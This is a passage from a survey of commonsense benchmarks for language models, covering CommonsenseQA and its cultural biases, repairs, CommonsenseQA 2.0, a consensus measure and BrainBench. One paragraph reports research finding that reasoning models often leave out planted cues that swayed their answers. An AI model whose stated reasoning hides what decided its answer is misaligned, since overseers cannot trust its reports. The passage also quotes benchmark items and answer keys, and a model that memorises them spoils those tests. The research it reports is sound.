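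*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports larger gains on recall, despite its title. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 went from 20.1% to 41.4% correct with thinking, and its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 12.6% to 22.4% correct, but its wrong answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%, so it was declining fewer questions. CommonsenseQA always offers five options, which leaves little room for gains from declining fewer questions.

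Commonsense questions can also require long reasoning, but only if they are written to do so. On *SCoRE* (2025), which tests long chains of commonsense inference about space, time, nature and social relations, models trained to reason tended to beat general models from the same family. Results are less consistent for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did better on the theory-of-mind benchmark ToMBench, but worse on ToMATO in every pair of models compared.

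Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave out what decided the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested whether models mention cues planted in the prompt to sway their answers. Ordinary models rarely did, and models trained to reason did so more often, though how often varied a lot with the type of cue. A sensible explanation beside a CommonsenseQA answer is therefore only weak evidence of how the model chose it.

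### Whose common sense

The questions seem to favor test-takers with a particular background. Talmor and colleagues used only English concepts, ten people wrote most of the questions, and the paper does not report where those people lived. Some of the answers suggest an American background. One question asks in what geographic area a lizard is likely to be, and the correct answer is "west texas". Lizards live on every continent except Antarctica, so the answer probably reflects where a ConceptNet volunteer had seen one. The pork chop question also relies on an American association.

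Other questions depend on knowing English expressions. One asks what ignorance is often equated with, and the answer is "bliss", from the saying "ignorance is bliss". Another asks what happens when I "make a pig of myself" at breakfast. Someone who grew up with other idioms could have good common sense and still be puzzled by both.

Social conventions are less clear-cut. One question asks what physical gesture people are likely to make when they meet, and the answer is "shake hands". In Japan, a bow would be a natural reply, but it isn't among the options, and a Japanese test-taker would probably still choose the handshake over "talking" or "introducing yourself". Multiple choice therefore hides some cultural differences. The question about Billy's wife exposes one, since "train station" is a reasonable guess in London but a strange one in Chicago.

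Do and colleagues' analysis suggests that this problem is hard to avoid. The best signs that a question was common sense were that people learn its answer from their own experience and that the answer rests on shared belief rather than proof. Experience and shared beliefs vary more from place to place than facts in reference books. Removing every question that depends on local knowledge would therefore also remove some of the most genuine commonsense questions.

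The human scores have the same limits, because Palta and colleagues' raters all lived in the United States. Their agreement with the answer key doesn't show how well people elsewhere would do. People in other countries should still be able to answer many of the questions, such as the one about what makes dogs itch (fleas).

CommonsenseQA has counterparts in other languages, including JCommonsenseQA in Japanese. *mCSQA* (2024) covers several languages, and language models and people worked together to create its questions, using the same strategy for each language. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024) is a case study in Indonesian and Sundanese, a language spoken mainly in western Java.

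Translating the English questions would be cheaper than writing new ones, but it would carry "west texas" into every language and lose the saying about bliss. New questions can draw on local life, but scores on them aren't comparable with English scores. If a model scored 87% in English and 80% in Japanese, the gap might come from weaker knowledge of life in Japan or from harder questions. Using a language model to write the questions could also leave gaps, because a model with little information about Sundanese customs is unlikely to produce questions about them.

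## Repairing or replacing the test

Anyone who needs a commonsense test can keep CommonsenseQA, repair it or replace it. Keeping it makes sense for tracking a small model during training, and many older scores are available for comparison. Repairing it makes the level of a score easier to interpret, but there is little evidence that the repaired score predicts other abilities better. The replacements test things that CommonsenseQA barely covers, but they have serious flaws too. For a model that will serve people in a language other than English, one of the non-English tests is a better starting point.

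### Ways to repair CommonsenseQA

The easiest repair is to drop the 29 development questions that *VarBench* lists as faulty, which a tester can do with the answers from an existing run. The effect on the score is small. A model that scores 87% on the full set has about 1,062 correct answers out of 1,221. Its score on the remaining 1,192 questions would be 89.1% if it had missed all 29 faulty ones, or 86.7% if it had got them all right.

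A stricter filter would drop every question where plausibility ratings conflict with the answer key. If the 22.4% rate that Palta and colleagues found holds for the whole development set, the filter would remove about 270 questions. The margin of error for a score of 87% would grow only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

The ratings are better for finding doubtful questions than for correcting them. Keeping those questions and making the top-rated option the new correct answer would probably make the test worse. GPT-4 chose the top-rated option on 69.4% of the questions, 15 points less often than it chose the answer in the key. People's majority vote also matched the top-rated option less often than the key, by 10 points.

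Swapping in new answer options, as *VarBench* does, guards against memorised answers but can introduce new faults, and the new version needs its own human baseline. Scores from any of these repaired versions can't be compared directly with published results, so a tester should report the original score as well.

### Does repair make a benchmark more useful?

A cleaner benchmark should in principle better predict what a model can do elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 open models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They scored each model on four commonsense benchmarks and on a revised version of each.

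| Original | What the model does | Revision | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande, about 1,000 questions | works out what an ambiguous reference means | WinoWhat, about 1,000 | new wording |
| HellaSwag, about 10,000 | picks the most plausible continuation | GoldenSwag, about 1,500 | fewer questions |
| Social IQa, about 2,000 | infers people's motives and reactions | filtered Social IQa, about 1,300 | fewer questions |
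| PIQA, about 2,000 | picks the better way to do a physical task | PIQA-RUP, about 1,800 | new wording |

They also scored the models on eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge. These included False Beliefs, where the model tracks what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, where it follows a series of physical changes. Others covered sarcasm, indirect requests and the timing of events in a conversation.

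The revisions mostly left the models in the same order. WinoWhat changed the order, but the new order was no better at predicting how models ranked on the other tasks. The models' ranking on False Beliefs had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on WinoGrande but only 0.35 with their ranking on WinoWhat, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable gain in prediction from the other three revisions.

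The original benchmarks were also inconsistent predictors of performance on the tasks. A model's rank among the 23 differed by an average of six places between a commonsense benchmark and a task. After the researchers controlled for model size, family and scores on three tests of other abilities, no correlation between a benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. With 23 models, though, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

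Another of their analyses was more favourable. They fitted a prediction on five families and applied it to the sixth, measuring the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and below 0 for one worse than guessing the average. For False Beliefs, predicting from model size and the three other tests gave an R² of −0.28, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, adding them raised it from 0.04 to 0.45. On the sarcasm and emotion tasks, every prediction was worse than guessing the average. The benchmarks also predicted tasks from their own domain no better than tasks from other domains, so a high score on Social IQa is not specific evidence of social skill.

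### What this implies for CommonsenseQA

CommonsenseQA was not one of the four benchmarks, so the evidence about it is indirect. Social IQa is the closest parallel, since Palta and colleagues found the same share of disputed questions in it as in CommonsenseQA. Filtering Social IQa changed little, so filtering CommonsenseQA would probably also leave a broad range of open models in roughly the same order.

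This result can't safely be assumed to hold for the strongest models. The 23 models varied widely in size and age, and removing some questions is unlikely to reorder models whose scores are far apart. The top CommonsenseQA scores are only a few points apart, so the disputed questions could decide their order. The ranking changes in *BenchMarker*, which did cover CommonsenseQA, also suggest this.

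The results also don't show whether CommonsenseQA scores predict anything outside the test, before or after repair. Filtering mainly changes the level of the scores, which rank correlations ignore. Repair is therefore more useful for judging how close a model is to the ceiling than for choosing between models.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0

Two of the original benchmark's creators and five colleagues released CommonsenseQA 2.0 in 2021. It has no answer options and consists of 14,343 yes/no questions and statements. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues) describes the game used to collect them, in which players tried to fool a language model.

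The game gave each player a topic from ConceptNet and a phrase such as "larger than" or "is capable of". With the topic "playing card", one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". RoBERTa-large answered yes or no, and the player marked its answer as right or wrong. If the model was wrong, the player earned 5 points, plus 4 for using the topic and 4 for using the phrase. If the model was right, the player earned 3 points. Players on Mechanical Turk received $4.40 for reaching 300 points.

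To keep players from repeating one successful trick, the researchers retrained RoBERTa-large five times, each time on the questions collected so far. This also made later questions harder for other models. The strongest models' accuracy on new questions fell from 74% to 66% over the collection period.

A player could also "beat" the model by writing a confusing question or marking a correct answer as wrong. To prevent this, other players checked each question by answering it without seeing the writer's answer. The researchers labelled 2,753 questions themselves and used them to train a simple statistical model, which weighted each checker's answer by that person's accuracy and experience, then set the final answer or discarded the question. Writers lost 3 points for a discarded question and 2 if the final answer differed from theirs.

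The researchers also dropped questions from unreliable players and removed 421 that closely matched text in Google results. About 10% of the 144,682 questions players had written survived, compared with about 75% for the original CommonsenseQA. Questions cost an average of $0.17 each, around half the original's average. Fifty-five people wrote more than 85% of the questions, compared with ten for the original.

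The yes/no format tests whether a model can judge a single claim without ruling out alternatives. It also makes consistency easy to check. The researchers took 60 questions and wrote 276 variations, such as "A bird has wings" and "A bird has only one wing" for "A bird has 3 wings". Unicorn-11B, a version of T5 with extra training on commonsense benchmarks, answered 68.8% of the individual questions correctly, but got every question right in only 18.3% of the groups of related questions. GPT-3 did so in 3.3% of the groups, about what we would expect if its answers to related questions were independent.

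### Scores on CommonsenseQA 2.0

The first scores in the table come from *CommonsenseQA 2.0*. The scores for ChatGPT and Gemini Pro are calculated from percentages reported by Do and colleagues, which are consistent with 110 commonsense questions and 190 questions on referenced (look-up) knowledge. The two latest scores come from *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which used the questions to study how well confidence estimates work.

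| Model | Method | Questions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | prompted with five examples | test set | 52.9% |
| T5-11B | fine-tuned | test set | 67.8% |
| Unicorn-11B | fine-tuned | test set | 70.2% |
| Unicorn-11B | fine-tuned, with five Google snippets | test set | 73.3% |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | prompted without examples | 300 | 65.0% |
| Gemini Pro | prompted without examples | 300 | 73.3% |
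| EXAONE-Deep-32B | prompted, with reasoning | 984 from the training set | 78% |
| QwQ-32B | prompted, with reasoning | 990 from the training set | 82% |
| People, individually | | sample | 90.3% |
| People, by majority vote | | sample | 94.1% |

Random guessing scores 50% on this test and 20% on the original, so the same knowledge produces a higher score here. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer would need to know 64% of the answers to score 82% on this test, and about 84% to score 87% on the original.

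Recent scores are scarce, and the 78% and 82% are only a rough guide to how well current models do. Both scores come from training questions and from models with 32 or 33 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may well score higher.

The main weakness is that many questions test obscure facts. Do and colleagues classed 56% of a sample of 100 as referenced, with a margin of error of 10 points, compared with 27% for the original CommonsenseQA. One of their examples is "Electrons are smaller than mesons", where the answer is no. The game encourages such questions because obscure facts easily fool models. The Google filter removed only close matches, so players could get past it by rewording a fact. Google snippets raised Unicorn-11B's accuracy on questions about obscure facts from 60.8% to 83.3%, which suggests that its main problem on them was a lack of information.

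The answer key also contains errors, as only 92% of the questions that passed the statistical check had the right answer. Later filters may have raised that share, but a model score well above the human vote would need the same scrutiny as on the original test.

### Agreement instead of an answer key

CommonsenseQA and its successor assume that each question has one right answer. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) measures agreement with people instead. Its 4,407 statements came from news stories, campaign emails, ConceptNet, books of aphorisms and other sources. Each of 2,046 people in the United States rated 50 statements, so about 23 people rated each one.

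For each statement, a person or model says whether they agree with it and whether they think most other people would. Consensus is the share of statements on which their own view matches the majority's. Awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's view. The overall score, which Nguyen and colleagues call commonsensicality, is

√(consensus × awareness)

A model that matches the majority on 75% of statements and predicts it on 85% would score √(0.75 × 0.85), or about 80%.

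One of the statements is "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score. CommonsenseQA can't record that a model disagrees with the usual view but predicts it correctly.

The researchers also score each statement by how widely people share a view of it, combining consensus and awareness. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed with it and 21 thought others would. Consensus is twice the distance of the agreement rate from 50%, so here it is 2 × (0.864 − 0.5), or 0.73. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view, here 21 of 22, or 0.95. The score is the square root of the product of the two, which is 0.83. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability of agreeing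 but only 40% of saying that others would, so its score for the statement is √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60.

### Small models that outscore large ones

The 35 models averaged 71.9%, and 25 of them scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of the people. Flan-T5-XXL, a small open model from Google, scored 80.4%, about the same as GPT-4's 80.6% and well above Claude 3 Sonnet's 61.6%. It also ranked above Falcon-180B, a model about 16 times its size.

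Size did help within most families, where a model ten times larger scored 8.6 points higher on average. The surprising results come from comparing different families, and some may reflect how models answer yes/no questions. LLaMA-2-13B scored 46.5%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Missing knowledge alone doesn't easily explain this, especially as the smaller LLaMA-2-7B did better. The result resembles those on CommonsenseQA in which models can identify the text of the right option but can't pick its letter.

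A more basic weakness of the measure is that the majority can be wrong, or barely a majority. If 57% of all people agree with the statement about showing up, a new group of 21 would have a majority against it about a quarter of the time. A model would then lose points for the same answer that earned them with the first group. The statements also include many aphorisms and opinions, on which a thoughtful model might reasonably differ from most people. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, so the scores measure agreement with that population. A tester could adapt the measure to another group by collecting its ratings, which is harder to do with a fixed answer key.

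This approach works well for testing whether a model understands what people take for granted, but poorly for testing whether its everyday beliefs are true.

### BrainBench

A model may know an everyday fact and still fail to use it. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests this with 100 trick questions in 20 categories. In one question, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and wants to know whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. In another, the internet is down and someone must choose between googling a solution and calling the provider.

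Models answer these questions in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options, and another language model judges whether the conclusion is right. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, giving each question to each model several times. Consistency is the share of questions a model got right every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
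| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |

GPT-4o scored much lower on BrainBench than its 87.3% on CommonsenseQA. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is far larger on BrainBench than the differences between recent models on CommonsenseQA, so BrainBench can separate models that the older test can't. Extended thinking added only about 3 points for each of the two models that Tang tested with and without it. On questions about physical constraints, such as the rental car question, it raised GPT-5.4's score but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's.

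However, the test has only 100 questions, so the margin of error on the top score is about 8 points, and each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results count 300 answers per model, which means three runs, an easier standard of consistency.

Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test any people on them. Three of the questions received no correct answer from any model, which Tang reads as a shared blind spot. The answer keys for those three could also be wrong, and only human answers could show which explanation is right. The questions are public, so later models may have trained on them.

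The eight models that Tang tested on BrainBench are older than the GPT-6 models in the 2026 CommonsenseQA results, and there seem to be no published BrainBench scores for newer ones. The top score of 80.3% is therefore probably no longer the best a model can do.
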